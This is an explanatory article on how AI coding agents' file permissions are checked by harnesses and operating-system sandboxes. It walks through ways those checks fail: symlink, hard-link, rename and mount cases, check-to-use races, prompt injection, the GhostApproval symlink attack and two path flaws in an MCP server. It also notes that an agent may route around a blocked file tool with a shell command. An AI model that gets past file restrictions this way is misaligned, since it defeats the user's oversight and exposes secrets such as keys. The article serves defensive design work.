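# File and tool permissions for AI agents: rules that name paths, rules that name objects, and capabilities

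## Files, names and the places where an agent's access is checked

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to work on software by reading files, editing them and running commands. Its permissions are the rules for which files it may read or change and which tools and commands it may use. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor come with such rules, and most let users add their own.

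Any such rule has to identify what it protects. It can give a file's path, meaning its name and place in the directory tree. It can attach to the file itself, wherever the file is. It can name a tool or command rather than a file. The permission can also be an object capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies one object and permits stated operations on it. These approaches usually give the same result, but they differ when one file has two names, when a name passes from one file to another, or when a task needs files that nobody listed in advance.

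### From the model's request to a change on disk

The model produces text and does not access files directly. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are requests to use a tool, such as a file editor or a shell, with stated arguments. The harness, the program that runs the agent, passes the user's prompt to the model, carries out each tool call and returns the result to the model for the next step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop that can run for hundreds of rounds in one session.

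An agent can reach the file system through two kinds of tool. The harness's own code runs the built-in tools for reading, writing and searching files, so it can inspect the path passed to them as an argument. The shell tool passes a command line, such as `make test`, to a shell. The shell starts `make`, which starts a compiler and a test runner, which in turn start any scripts the project contains. The harness receives only the text `make test`, which doesn't list the files these programs will open.

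All of these programs run with the user's permissions. On Unix systems, the kernel, the core of the operating system, decides file access mainly by the account a process runs under, and a new process inherits that account from the one that started it. A test script four steps removed from the agent can therefore open any file the user can open, including private SSH keys. This is called ambient authority, which is permission that applies to whatever a program names, without the program stating which permission it is using. The script's request to open a key file isn't tied to the task the user set.

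The word "capability" has several meanings that are easy to confuse. Linux divides the powers of the administrator account into about forty units that it also calls capabilities. One of them, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers mounting file systems and many other administrative operations. A Linux capability doesn't identify a particular file or object. A process that holds one can use it on anything the process names, so it is a form of ambient authority and nearly the opposite of an object capability. Recent papers on agents also use the word for a permission entry that the harness keeps and checks at each tool call, though "scoped grant" is a less confusing name for that.

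### Names, inodes and handles

Suppose a developer, Ana, keeps the code of an online shop in `/home/ana/shop`. Her agent may write inside the project, but it may not read `secrets.env`, which holds her payment keys. Part of her home directory looks like this, with invented inode numbers:

```
/home/ana/
├── .cache/                   inode 2200
├── shared/                   inode 2300
│   └── settings.json         inode 2301
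└── shop/                     inode 4100
    ├── app.py                inode 4101
    ├── secrets.env           inode 4102
    ├── old/                  inode 4150
    │   └── env.bak           inode 4102
    └── config/               inode 4160
        └── settings.json     inode 4161 -> /home/ana/shared/settings.json
```

A directory is a list of entries that each pair a name with an inode, the file system's record of a file. The inode holds the file's owner, permission bits, size and the location of its contents, but not its name.

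To open `/home/ana/shop/app.py`, the kernel starts at the root directory and finds the entry `home`. It follows that entry to an inode, checks that the process may pass through the directory, looks for `ana` there, and repeats these steps until `app.py` leads to inode 4101. It checks that the permission bits on that inode allow the access the process requested, then returns a handle, a reference to the opened file that Unix calls a file descriptor. The program then reads and writes through the handle without using the path. If Ana renames or deletes `app.py`, the handle still leads to inode 4101.

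A program that checks a path and then opens it looks the path up twice. In the interval between the lookups, called the check-to-use gap, another process can make the path lead somewhere else. The program can close this gap for that file by opening it first and then examining the handle, because the handle cannot be redirected.

`config/settings.json` is a symbolic link, a small file that contains another path. A lookup that reaches the link normally continues at that path. Resolving every symbolic link and `..` part in a path gives its canonical path, which here is `/home/ana/shared/settings.json`, outside the project.

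The entry `old/env.bak` is a hard link, which means it is a second directory entry for inode 4102, with the same standing as `secrets.env`. Neither entry points to the other, so there is nothing to resolve, and both paths are already canonical. A check that canonicalises paths therefore catches the symbolic link but not the hard link.

A rename changes directory entries, but the file keeps its inode. Renaming requires write permission on the directory and usually none on the file, so a process that cannot read `secrets.env` may still be able to rename it. If the new name already exists, the rename replaces it in a single step. The name then refers to the renamed file's inode, and the file system frees the old inode once no directory entry or open handle refers to it. Moving a file to another file system copies it and deletes the original, and the copy has a new inode.

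A mount attaches a file system to the directory tree. A bind mount makes an existing file or directory visible at a second place, and containers commonly use one to present a project as `/workspace`. Every file in the project then has two canonical paths but only one inode. Inode numbers are unique only within one file system, and the system can reuse them after a deletion, so a stored number alone is a poor long-term identifier for a file.

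### Three places to check

Zhong and colleagues distinguish three places where harnesses check access: a policy on the built-in file tools, a filter on shell commands, and a sandbox. A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on a process and its children.

Checking access is easy for built-in tools, because the harness has the path before the tool runs. The same policy does not automatically cover the shell. If it stops the file-reading tool from opening `secrets.env`, the command `cat secrets.env` may still print the file. Some harnesses now block some of these commands too. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, Claude Code also applies a denied path to commands it recognises, such as `cat` and `sed`, and to files that a command line names as the target of a redirection. This does not block a Python script that opens the file itself.

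Filters compare the text of a command with patterns. A filter can block `rm` but not a Python program that deletes the same file with `os.remove`, because the program's text doesn't match the pattern. Anthropic says its rules for shell commands cover the form the model usually produces and are not "a security boundary around the program".

A sandbox restricts what processes do, however the command was written. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, git, package managers and test runners that Codex starts inherit the same limits. But a sandbox restricts only the processes inside it. Anthropic states that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, while the file tools, hooks (commands that users attach to events in a session) and Model Context Protocol servers (which connect external tools through a shared standard) run directly on the host. The University of Vermont therefore tells its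 users that a sandbox entry that denies reading does not apply to the built-in Read tool. To stop the agent from reading `secrets.env`, Ana needs both the harness's rule for the file tools and the sandbox for everything the shell starts.

A single setting can also apply in some of these places and not others. Cursor lets users hide files by listing them in `.cursorignore`. According to a reply to Der_Simon in *Documentation feedback*, on Cursor's forum, the built-in tools always check this list, but it applies to shell commands only when they run inside the sandbox. According to a reply in another thread, *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository*, the sandbox applies the list only in projects under Git, because scanning an unbounded directory tree for matches would use too many resources. If Ana had never run `git init`, a sandboxed `cat secrets.env`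 would have succeeded.

The table is based on Zhong and colleagues' comparison of six harnesses, with changes where the vendors' later documentation contradicts or refines it. The rows for Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot are unchanged. Landlock, bubblewrap and seccomp are mechanisms for confining processes on Linux, and Seatbelt is the mechanism built into macOS.

| Harness | Built-in file tools | Filter on shell commands | Sandbox for shell commands | State of |
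|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before project writes and before access outside; users add rules per path or tool | Built-in list of read-only commands; wildcard rules | Opt-in; bubblewrap or Seatbelt | Oct–Nov 2026 |
| Codex | Allows project access; outside, asks before reads and denies writes | 120 default rules; users add command prefixes | On by default; on Linux bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as fallback; rules per path in beta | Jun–Jul 2026 |
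| OpenCode | Allows access inside and outside the project; asks before reading `.env` files; rules per path | Allows all commands by default; wildcard rules | None | Nov 2026; sandbox column from the 2026 paper |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before project writes; denies access outside; rules per tool | 75 default rules; users add regular expressions | Opt-in; Docker | 2026 paper |
| Cursor | Allows project edits except to configuration files; allows reads outside unless the user restricts them | Allowlist; in Auto-review mode a classifier judges calls that run outside the sandbox | On in Auto-review mode; Seatbelt on macOS, Landlock on Linux with bubblewrap as fallback | Sep–Nov 2026 |
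| VS Code Copilot | Asks before project writes; denies access outside | 122 default rules; users add regular expressions | Opt-in; bubblewrap | 2026 paper |

Several of these entries changed within a year. Zhong and colleagues recorded OpenCode as asking before access outside the project, but by November OpenCode's *Permissions* listed outside access as allowed by default. OpenCode's remaining prompt depends on how a file's name ends, so it would appear for `secrets.env` but not for `old/env.bak`. Zhong and colleagues list Landlock as Codex's sandbox, while OpenAI's *Permissions* lists bubblewrap and seccomp first. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the option to ask before reads outside the project dates from 1 October 2026.

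Cursor's documentation is not quite consistent about what happens by default. *Run Modes* says Auto-review has been the recommended default since May, but in September *Agent Security* still said that terminal commands needed approval unless the user configured otherwise. Protection also depends on the user's machine. In May, Cursor's *Terminal* said that the sandbox required Linux kernel 6.2 or later and that Cursor would ask for approval on older systems. Knowing which product someone uses is therefore a weak guide to what protects their files.

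Approval prompts and access limits are also separate controls, though people often confuse them. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of teaching slides, distinguishes what an agent can access from when it must ask. Codex has a setting for each. An approval prompt for `make test` shows Ana that a command is about to run, but it doesn't limit what the command does once she agrees.

### A mistaken agent and an injected one

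An agent can go wrong in two ways. The model may misunderstand the task, go beyond it or get a command wrong. It may also follow instructions that an attacker has placed in material it reads, such as a web page or a bug report, as if the user had given them, which is called prompt injection. Of the 290 public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, 130 involved a wrong action by the model and 21 involved a prompt injection. I would not read these counts as the ratio of the two dangers.

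 People who lose their work complain in public, while a stolen key may go unnoticed for good.

A rule that prevents accidents may not stop an attacker. A mistaken agent mostly takes the usual route, so a filter that catches the usual form of a command prevents many accidents. An attacker can choose a route that the rule's author never considered, such as a link, a renamed file or a script. However, an agent intent on finishing a task may also try another route, such as running `cat` after the file tool has blocked it. A hostile build script in a downloaded package doesn't need to deceive the model, because it uses Ana's permissions directly when the agent runs an ordinary build.

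Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, separates persuading a model to attempt an action from what the operating system then allows. A well-behaved model can still do damage if nothing constrains it, and a model under prompt injection cannot carry out an action that the system refuses. File permissions control what the operating system allows, so they can limit the harm in both cases without determining whether the model was injected.

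### Six cases

Under Ana's policy, the agent may write only inside `/home/ana/shop` and may not read `secrets.env`. Six situations test which files and directories those words refer to.

| Case | Situation | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic link | `config/settings.json` leads to `/home/ana/shared/settings.json` | No write reaches the shared file unless Ana has approved that file |
| Hard link | `old/env.bak` and `secrets.env` are entries for the same inode | The agent can read neither |
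| Rename | `secrets.env` becomes `notes.txt` | The agent cannot read `notes.txt` |
| Replacement on save | An editor writes a temporary file and renames it over `secrets.env` | The agent can read neither the new file nor the temporary one |
| Second mount | The project also appears at `/workspace` | Each file gets the same decision at both places |
| Outside build files | A build must write to `~/.cache` | The build finishes, and the rest of the home directory stays closed to writes |

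How to treat the hard link depends least on what Ana meant, because she wants to keep her payment keys from the agent and the keys are the same under either name. An ordinary copy would be harder to judge, because it has its own inode and shares only its contents with the original. The second mount is nearly as clear as the hard link, unless someone deliberately made `/workspace` read-only, in which case the stricter limit should apply there. The practical danger is that rules naming only `/home/ana/shop` have no effect inside a container where the project exists only as `/workspace`. Ana will notice if a permission doesn't work there, but she may not notice that a prohibition has stopped blocking the agent.

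The right response to a symbolic link depends on how the link came to be there. UT Austin's slides describe a link inside a project that leads to payroll data, which calls for resolving the path and refusing access. If Ana made her link on purpose, to share settings between projects, and then asks the agent to change those settings, a prompt that shows the real destination would serve her better than a flat refusal. Replacing the link with an ordinary file would comply with the policy but cut the shop off from her shared settings without warning.

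After the rename, protection should follow the inode to its new name, but after the save, which replaces the protected inode with a new one, protection should stay with the name and cover the new inode. A rule that tracks only the inode or only the name gets one of these cases wrong. The right result for a rename also depends on who did it and why. If Ana removed the keys and turned the file into real notes, she may well want the agent to read it, but a rename by the agent should never lift a restriction on the agent. The permission bits and the directory entry look the same in both cases.

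With the build, the files are easy to identify, but it is unclear whether asking for a build includes permission to write to the cache. Usually it does, because the task is otherwise impossible. Granting access to all of `~/.cache` is still broad. Other projects use it, and OpenAI warns that later tools, running outside the original sandbox, can execute files from shared directories, so a bad write there can affect much more than the shop. Access to one tool's subdirectory would be narrower. A private cache for this project would be narrower still, but the build would have to download everything again, and Ana's two-line policy doesn't cover whether she would accept that.

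## Path rules checked by the program that runs the agent

When the model calls a tool to open a file, the harness receives a string and has to work out which file that string will lead to. This takes several steps, and each flaw described below comes from a step that a harness skipped, got wrong or did too late.

### From the requested path to the opened file

The harness first makes the requested path absolute by joining it to the working directory, `/home/ana/shop`, so `app.py` becomes `/home/ana/shop/app.py`. But the result can be outside that directory. In Python, joining `/home/ana/shop` to `/etc/passwd` gives `/etc/passwd`, because an absolute second part replaces the first. Model Context Protocol's *path_security*, which documents a module in the protocol's Python library, warns about this, and the module's `safe_join` function rejects absolute parts.

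The next step is to resolve the `..` parts, each of which means "go up one directory". The path `/home/ana/shop/../.ssh/id_ed25519` begins with the project's path but leads to a private SSH key. Removing `..` and the directory before it gives `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`, which is outside the project. A `..` counts only when it is a complete part of the path, so the text-only check in the same Python module accepts `1.0..2.0`. It also accepts `a/../b` but flags `a/../../b`, which leads above its starting point.

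Cleaning up the text of a path doesn't reveal symbolic links, so the harness has to query the file system to find them. For example, `/home/ana/shop/config/settings.json` is a link to `/home/ana/shared/settings.json`, but the path itself doesn't show this.

The order of these two steps also matters. Suppose Ana adds a link, `shop/assets`, that leads to the directory `/home/ana/shared`, and the agent requests `assets/../.cache/index`. Text cleaning removes `assets/..` and gives `/home/ana/shop/.cache/index`. The kernel first follows `assets` to `/home/ana/shared` and then goes up a level, reaching `/home/ana/.cache/index`. A harness that checks the cleaned text but opens the original string would therefore open a file it hadn't checked.

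A file that the agent is about to create can't be resolved, because it doesn't exist yet. So the program usually resolves the parent directory and appends the new name.

The harness then compares the result with its rules. A test for the prefix `/home/ana/shop` would accept `/home/ana/shop-private/plan.txt`, although `shop-private` is a separate directory next to the project. The harness therefore has to compare paths part by part, or at least require a slash after `shop`.

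| Requested path | After cleaning the text | Canonical path | Inside the project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `app.py` | `/home/ana/shop/app.py` | The same | Yes |
| `../shop-private/plan.txt` | `/home/ana/shop-private/plan.txt` | The same | No, but a bare prefix test accepts it |
| `config/settings.json` | `/home/ana/shop/config/settings.json` | `/home/ana/shared/settings.json` | No, but only resolving the link shows it |
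| `old/env.bak` | `/home/ana/shop/old/env.bak` | The same | Yes, and it holds the payment keys |

Only then does the harness open the file, and the kernel looks the path up again from the beginning.

### Two errors in a reference server

The Model Context Protocol project publishes a filesystem server as a reference implementation, which other developers can run or copy. The user gives the server a list of allowed directories, and it is supposed to refuse access to anything outside them. In 2025, the server turned out to have a prefix error and a link error.

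The National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws, lists the prefix error in *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* (2025). The server tested whether the requested path started with the text of an allowed directory's path, so permission for `/home/ana/shop` would also have given access to `/home/ana/shop-private`. At least two people found the error independently. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* describes noticing it during a quick review of the public source code.

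The link error, described in NVD's *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* (2025), occurred even though the server resolved links. According to Beber's *EscapeRoute*, the server followed the link, determined that the target was outside the allowed directories and raised an error. But the code that caught the error was meant for files that don't exist yet, so it checked the directory containing the link, confirmed that this directory was allowed, and approved the original path. A handler that distinguished missing files from forbidden ones would have avoided the problem.

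Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025, and the patch came out on 1 July. According to NVD, versions 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01 fix them. GitHub scored each flaw 7.3 out of 10, which counts as high.

### Claude Code's file rules

Claude Code has three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets a tool run without approval, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the call. Anthropic states that Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and that the first match decides. A more specific rule gets no priority. A deny rule in any settings file overrides an allow rule in any other file.

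Rules for files take the form `Read(pattern)` or `Edit(pattern)`. The patterns follow the syntax of `.gitignore` files, in which `*` matches within one part of a path and `**` matches across directories. Where a pattern applies depends on how it begins:

| Deny rule | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `Read(//home/ana/shop/secrets.env)` | That absolute path |
| `Read(~/shop/secrets.env)` | The same file, counted from Ana's home directory |
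| `Read(/secrets.env)` | In project settings, `secrets.env` at the top of the working directory; in Ana's user settings, `~/.claude/secrets.env` |
| `Read(secrets.env)` | Any file of that name at any depth below the current directory |

The single slash is an easy mistake to make. If Ana puts `Read(/home/ana/shop/secrets.env)` in her user settings, the rule applies to a path beneath `~/.claude` that doesn't exist, and the agent can still read her keys. Claude Code also accepts a rule such as `Write(docs/**)` but never matches it against an edit, because `Edit` rules cover all the tools that change files.

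The fixed order also makes it hard to write the half of Ana's policy that allows writes only inside the project. If she denies `Edit(//**)` and allows `Edit(//home/ana/shop/**)`, the deny rule matches first and blocks writes to the project too. Patterns that begin with `!` can make exceptions to a deny rule, but not to one anchored with `//`. Ana has to rely instead on the default, under which Claude Code asks before it writes outside the working directory, or choose a mode that refuses any action that would otherwise need a prompt. The fixed order does prevent a later allow rule from accidentally weakening a prohibition.

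When a requested path is a link, the program checks its rules against both that path and the file it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. A link inside the project therefore can't extend an allow rule to a file outside it, and a link with a harmless name can't get round a deny rule. The Edit and Write tools won't write to a path that is itself a link, and they direct the model to the target instead. Ana's `config/settings.json` links to `/home/ana/shared/settings.json`, so the model would have to request the second path, and in Manual mode she would see that path in the permission prompt.

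Rules can contain links too, and resolving the requested path is of little use if the rule still contains one. On macOS, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`. Before version 2.1.268, a deny rule written for a linked directory did not cover a request that used the directory's real location.

A path rule doesn't cover all tools equally. A `Read` deny rule also stops Edit and Write on the same path, but blocking the notebook editing tool takes a separate `Edit` rule. Anthropic describes coverage of search tools as best-effort, and a script started from the shell can still open a denied file.

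OpenAI's Codex starts with a sandbox instead. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox is either `read-only` or `workspace-write`, and the agent requests approval when it needs to go beyond that limit. A separate reviewer agent can answer these requests in the user's place, but the file limits stay the same. The write half of Ana's policy is thus a single setting in Codex. Hiding one file inside the project is harder and depends on path rules that were still in beta in mid-2026. According to UT Austin, Claude Code's rules determine, at the tool level, both what the agent can reach and when it must ask, while a sandbox extends the boundary below the tools.

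### GhostApproval: approving an edit under the wrong name

An approval prompt is also a kind of path check, in which a person does the checking. It works only if the prompt names the file that will change. In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* reported that a symbolic link in a repository could lead six coding assistants to write outside the project. The link had the name of an ordinary settings file, and the repository included instructions for the agent to edit it. The link could point to a file that controls who may log in to the developer's machine.

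The six products failed at different steps. Three showed the user a prompt or a proposed change that named the link but not its target. Two wrote to the disk and only then offered a way to undo the change, and one showed no prompt.

| Assistant | What failed | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The prompt named the link | Rejected the report; current versions resolve the link and warn |
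| Cursor | The proposed change showed the link's path | Fixed in version 3.0; CVE-2026-50549 |
| Google Antigravity | The permission dialog showed the link's path | Fixed on 22 May 2026; CVE under consideration |
| Amazon Q Developer | It wrote before the user could decide | Fixed in language server 1.69.0; CVE-2026-12958 |
| Windsurf | It wrote before the Accept and Reject buttons appeared | Acknowledged the report; no further update |
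| Augment | It read and wrote through links without a prompt | Acknowledged the report; no further update |

Resolving the path before showing the prompt would have fixed the first three. It wouldn't have been enough for Amazon Q and Windsurf, because they show the user an undo button after the change has already been made, when even a correct name is too late to prevent it.

In several of these tests, the model had already identified the actual file. In reasoning quoted by Wiz, Claude Code recognized the supposed project file as a shell configuration file, but the permission prompt still named `project_settings.json`. The harness can't rely on the model to report such a discovery, particularly when the model may be following an attacker's instructions.

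Anthropic replied that the case fell outside its threat model, the list of attacks that a product is meant to withstand. The user had confirmed at the start of the session that they trusted the folder, and had then approved the edit. This reply has considerable merit. Trusting a folder in Claude Code activates the allow rules in its project settings, and an ordinary build runs the folder's scripts with the user's permissions. Once the user has trusted a hostile repository, an attacker has easier routes than a link. A vendor can't use a path check to guarantee safety inside a folder that the user has wrongly trusted.

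Wiz answers that consent requires accurate information. Someone who approves a change to `project_settings.json` hasn't agreed to a change in their login files. Wiz seems right on the second of Anthropic's two points. The prompt exists for edits that trust in the folder doesn't already cover, and approval of one file is poor evidence of approval for another, though that trust may well excuse what the folder's own scripts do. The fix also takes little extra work, since the harness already has to resolve the path to apply its rules.

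Anthropic's product has moved in this direction, though Anthropic and Wiz give different accounts of when. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that an internal review had led it to ship the warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. Wiz's post gives later versions for Claude Code, with 2.1.42 in its table and 2.1.173 onward in its text. Wiz doesn't reconcile the three numbers. Wiz also has an interest in the comparison. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* points out that Wiz belongs to Google, whose Antigravity is among the products that received a fix.

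### The gap between checking and opening

Even a harness that resolves every link and shows the right name can open the wrong file. Suppose the agent asks to write `config/prices.json`. The harness resolves the path, finds that it stays inside the project and approves it. Before the harness opens the file, a test script still running in the background moves `config` aside and puts a link to `/home/ana/shared` in its place. The harness then opens the path it approved, and the kernel follows the link to `/home/ana/shared/prices.json`.

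Opening the canonical path instead of the requested one makes no difference, because a canonical path is still text and is known to be free of links only at the moment of resolution. Model Context Protocol acknowledges this limit in its own `safe_join`, whose link check it calls "point-in-time". It recommends adding an option that refuses links when the file is opened, or using operating-system features that confine a lookup to one directory. The option, `O_NOFOLLOW`, applies only to the last part of a path, so it would not have caught the swapped `config` directory.

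GitHub's *Potential file system race condition*, a page of advice for programmers, recommends using file descriptors instead of file names wherever possible. For reading, it is enough to open the file first and then check the descriptor. Writing needs more care because many programs open a file in a mode that empties it immediately, so a check after opening would be too late to save the contents. Opening files relative to a directory descriptor is a more thorough remedy.

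Approval prompts can stretch the gap from a fraction of a second to however long Ana takes to answer. Anthropic states that when a Claude Code tool opens an approved file, the tool confirms that the path still leads to the approved location. This check catches a swap made while the prompt was on screen. The documentation doesn't specify whether Claude Code examines the open handle or looks up the path again, so it's unclear whether the check also closes the last short interval.

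The gap matters most when a hostile script runs in a sandbox and the harness's file tools don't. The script can't write to `/home/ana/shared` itself, but it can rearrange the project so that the harness writes there for it. The harness is then a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own permissions for a party that lacks them. A script that runs with all of Ana's permissions doesn't need this gap, because it can open the shared file directly.

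The same problem also occurs more slowly, between an agent's tool calls. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies this version, which security researchers call time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU). An agent might read a file, spend some seconds on the next step and then write an edit based on contents that Ana has since changed. The path is correct throughout, so no path check would detect the change.

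Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 tasks taken from AgentDojo, an existing test environment in which agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel bookings and office work. The researchers labelled a task vulnerable if an early call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged, and 56 of the 66 qualified. They then tried three defences, mainly with the model GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's prompt reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
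- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls found 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Fusing two calls into one tool cut the average interval between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the Slack tasks.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks that is a difference of about three, too few to establish much. The 12% is also far lower than the share of plans that were vulnerable (55 out of 66), so the two figures evidently count different things. The fused tools look like the most useful result, because a shorter interval helps whether or not anyone has recognised the danger in advance. But the tasks involve inboxes and calendars, with no links or directories swapped during a file operation, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a coding agent's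 path check fails in this way.

The interval can also fall within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines agents that operate a web browser, where the page can change after the agent picks a button but before the click arrives.

### Results on the six cases

In this example, Ana starts Claude Code in `/home/ana/shop` with the deny rule `Read(secrets.env)`, and nothing changes between the permission check and the file access. The results apply to the built-in file tools.

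| Case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic link | Correct | The tools refuse to write through the link, and the shared file needs its own approval |
| Hard link | Wrong | `old/env.bak` is already canonical and matches no deny rule |
| Rename | Wrong | `notes.txt` matches no deny rule |
| Replacement on save | Partly correct | The rule covers the new `secrets.env`, but the temporary file only if its name matches |
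| Second mount | Depends on the pattern | A bind mount is not a link, so resolving the path doesn't connect the two places |
| Outside build files | Partly correct | The build finishes, but the file rules don't restrict what it writes |

Ana can add patterns such as `Read(*.bak)`, but they only cover names she predicts. A harness could catch the hard link `old/env.bak` by comparing the inode of each requested file with the inodes of the denied ones. This would work while `secrets.env` exists, but after a rename the denied path would have no file to compare with, unless the harness had recorded the inode beforehand. Refusing every file with more than one directory entry would be simpler, but some package managers hard-link a project's dependencies to a shared store, and the agent would lose access to them.

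With the second mount, whether the file is protected depends on how the rule is worded. If the harness runs in a container and starts in `/workspace`, the relative rule `Read(secrets.env)` still works, but `Read(//home/ana/shop/secrets.env)` protects nothing. If both places are visible and the session starts in `/home/ana/shop`, the relative rule doesn't cover `/workspace/secrets.env`, which is then protected only by the general prompt for access outside the project. `Read(//**/secrets.env)` would cover both files and every other file of that name on the machine.

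The build writes to `~/.cache` through the shell, so the harness has no path to check. Without a sandbox, the build could also write anywhere else in Ana's home directory.

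## Path rules enforced by the operating system

When Ana's agent runs a build, the kernel receives file paths that the harness does not. Every program in the build must go through the kernel to open, rename or delete a file, so a rule enforced there applies to every program the build starts, directly or indirectly. AppArmor and bubblewrap provide such rules on Linux, as does Seatbelt on macOS. All three still identify files by path, so hard links and renames remain awkward to handle.

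### AppArmor

AppArmor is a part of the Linux kernel that provides mandatory access control: a system policy sets limits that neither the restricted program nor the owners of the files can relax. An administrator writes a profile for a program, and AppArmor refuses any file access that the profile doesn't allow, even if the program runs under the administrator account. Programs without a profile run as usual. The file rules in a simplified profile for Ana's agent could look like this:

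```
/usr/bin/** ix,
/** r,
/home/ana/shop/** rwl,
deny /home/ana/shop/secrets.env rwl,
```

The letter `r` stands for reading, `w` for writing, `l` for creating a hard link under that name, and `ix` for starting a program that inherits the profile.

AppArmor compares these rules with a path it reconstructs, rather than the path the program supplied. The kernel first looks up the supplied path in the normal way, following any symbolic links. This produces two internal records, one for the directory entry and one for the mount through which the process reached it. From these records AppArmor builds the full path, free of links and `..` parts, that it checks against the profile. Andreas Gruenbacher and Seth Arnold describe these steps in AppArmor's technical documentation, which dates from about 2007 and still ships with version 4.1.

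AppArmor checks the path after the kernel looks up the file and before it allows access, and the kernel then opens the object it already found. This removes the gap between check and use that harnesses have. If a script replaces `config` with a link to `/home/ana/shared`, the lookup ends at `/home/ana/shared/prices.json`, and AppArmor refuses the write based on that path. AppArmor also uses the current path. If a process changes into `shop/config` and Ana renames the directory to `shop/conf` before the process creates `prices.json`, AppArmor checks `shop/conf/prices.json`, even though the process never used that path.

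AppArmor does not repeat the check for each read or write through an open handle. It checks again when a process passes the handle to another process with a different profile. But according to the technical documentation, it exempts handles that an unconfined process opened, so a harness running without a profile could pass an open `secrets.env` to a confined script.

AppArmor controls the creation of hard links, which give an existing file a new name. According to AppArmor's manual for version 5.0, the plain `l` permission allows a link only if the new name carries no more permissions than the old one. The agent can't link `shop/copy.env` to `secrets.env`, because the new name would be readable and the old one isn't. It also can't gain write access to the shared settings file by linking it into the project. A profile can turn this check off with a longer form of the rule that specifies both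 the new name and the old one and omits the word `subset`.

The test does not affect existing links. `old/env.bak` matches the project rule but not the deny rule, so the agent can read the keys. *Security Anti-Pattern* (2006) made this objection to path rules in general, and supporters of labels (security tags stored with the file) have repeated it ever since.

AppArmor restricts renaming more than ordinary Unix permissions do, which require only write permission on the directory. According to the technical documentation, AppArmor requires read and write permission on the old name and write permission on the new one. The agent therefore can't rename `secrets.env` to `notes.txt`, but if Ana does so from a program without a profile, the agent can read `notes.txt`. Renaming a directory also changes the path of everything inside it. If the keys were in `config/secrets.env`, an agent with write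 permission on `config/` could rename that directory, and the deny rule would then name a path that no longer exists.

AppArmor has no separate permission for renaming. An unfinished page on its wiki explains that when a file moves to another file system, the kernel can't connect the reads of the original with the writes to the copy. A program could often bypass a rule about renames by copying the file instead.

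### Seatbelt

A Seatbelt rule can name a file by its literal path, name a directory and everything below it, or match paths with a regular expression. Seatbelt checks these rules against the path after symbolic links are resolved. On macOS, `/tmp` is a symbolic link to `/private/tmp`, so Anthropic tells users who run all of Claude Code inside its standalone sandbox to allow writes to `/private/tmp`.

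A mistake in an allow rule soon becomes obvious, because a program that needs the directory fails. A deny rule written with the unresolved path is more dangerous, because nothing fails and the files stay accessible. Claude Code's built-in sandbox corrects for this on macOS. Anthropic states that if `~/.claude` is a link into a directory of configuration files, the sandbox also denies the real location. It says the sandbox does the same for literal paths that users deny, but does not mention patterns.

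Seatbelt checks writes as they happen, so a rule can cover files that don't exist when the command starts. If the agent clones another repository into `shop/vendor` halfway through a session, the rules that protect Git's files apply there too. On Linux, Anthropic's standalone sandbox builds its list of denied paths once, at launch, so the list leaves out a repository cloned later.

### Bubblewrap and mount views

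Bubblewrap doesn't compare each request with a list. It starts a program with its own view of the directory tree, built from mounts. The tool that starts bubblewrap chooses which directories appear in that view, where they appear and whether they are writable. A view for Ana's agent might contain:

```
/                              the host's file system, read-only
/home/ana/shop                 the same project directory, writable
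/home/ana/shop/secrets.env     an empty file covering the real one
/tmp                           a new, empty directory
```

A stricter view could omit most of `/home/ana`. The kernel would then tell the agent that `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` doesn't exist, because no entry in the agent's view has that name. A symbolic link doesn't get around this, since the kernel resolves it within the same view. The agent can't create a hard link across the boundary either, because Linux refuses to link between two mounts, even when both show the same file system. But an old hard link inside the project, `old/env.bak`, still works because the empty file covers only the entry `secrets.env`.

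Mount views can cause problems when programs replace files instead of editing them in place. Suppose Ana lets the agent write to one file outside the project, `/home/ana/shared/settings.json`, and the sandbox mounts only that file as writable. A program can overwrite the file in place, but an editor that saves by writing a temporary file and renaming it over the old one fails because the surrounding directory is still read-only. Even if the directory were writable, the kernel would refuse to rename a file over a mount point in the same view. Anthropic documents a related failure, in which `git merge` and `git checkout` stop with "unable to unlink old" when they need to replace a file that the sandbox protects. Ana can avoid the problem by mounting the whole directory as writable, but then the agent can write to everything in it.

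Bubblewrap has nothing to cover when a denied path doesn't exist yet. On Linux, Claude Code therefore creates an empty, read-only placeholder at the path while a sandboxed command runs, then removes it. If something kills the session first, the placeholder stays on Ana's disk. Later sessions mount it read-only again, and Claude Code may no longer be able to save her permission choices there. In the editor Zed, by contrast, an agent with access to an ordinary directory `/foo` can create `/foo/.git`, although Zed would have protected that directory had it existed when the sandbox started, according to Zed's *Sandboxing*.

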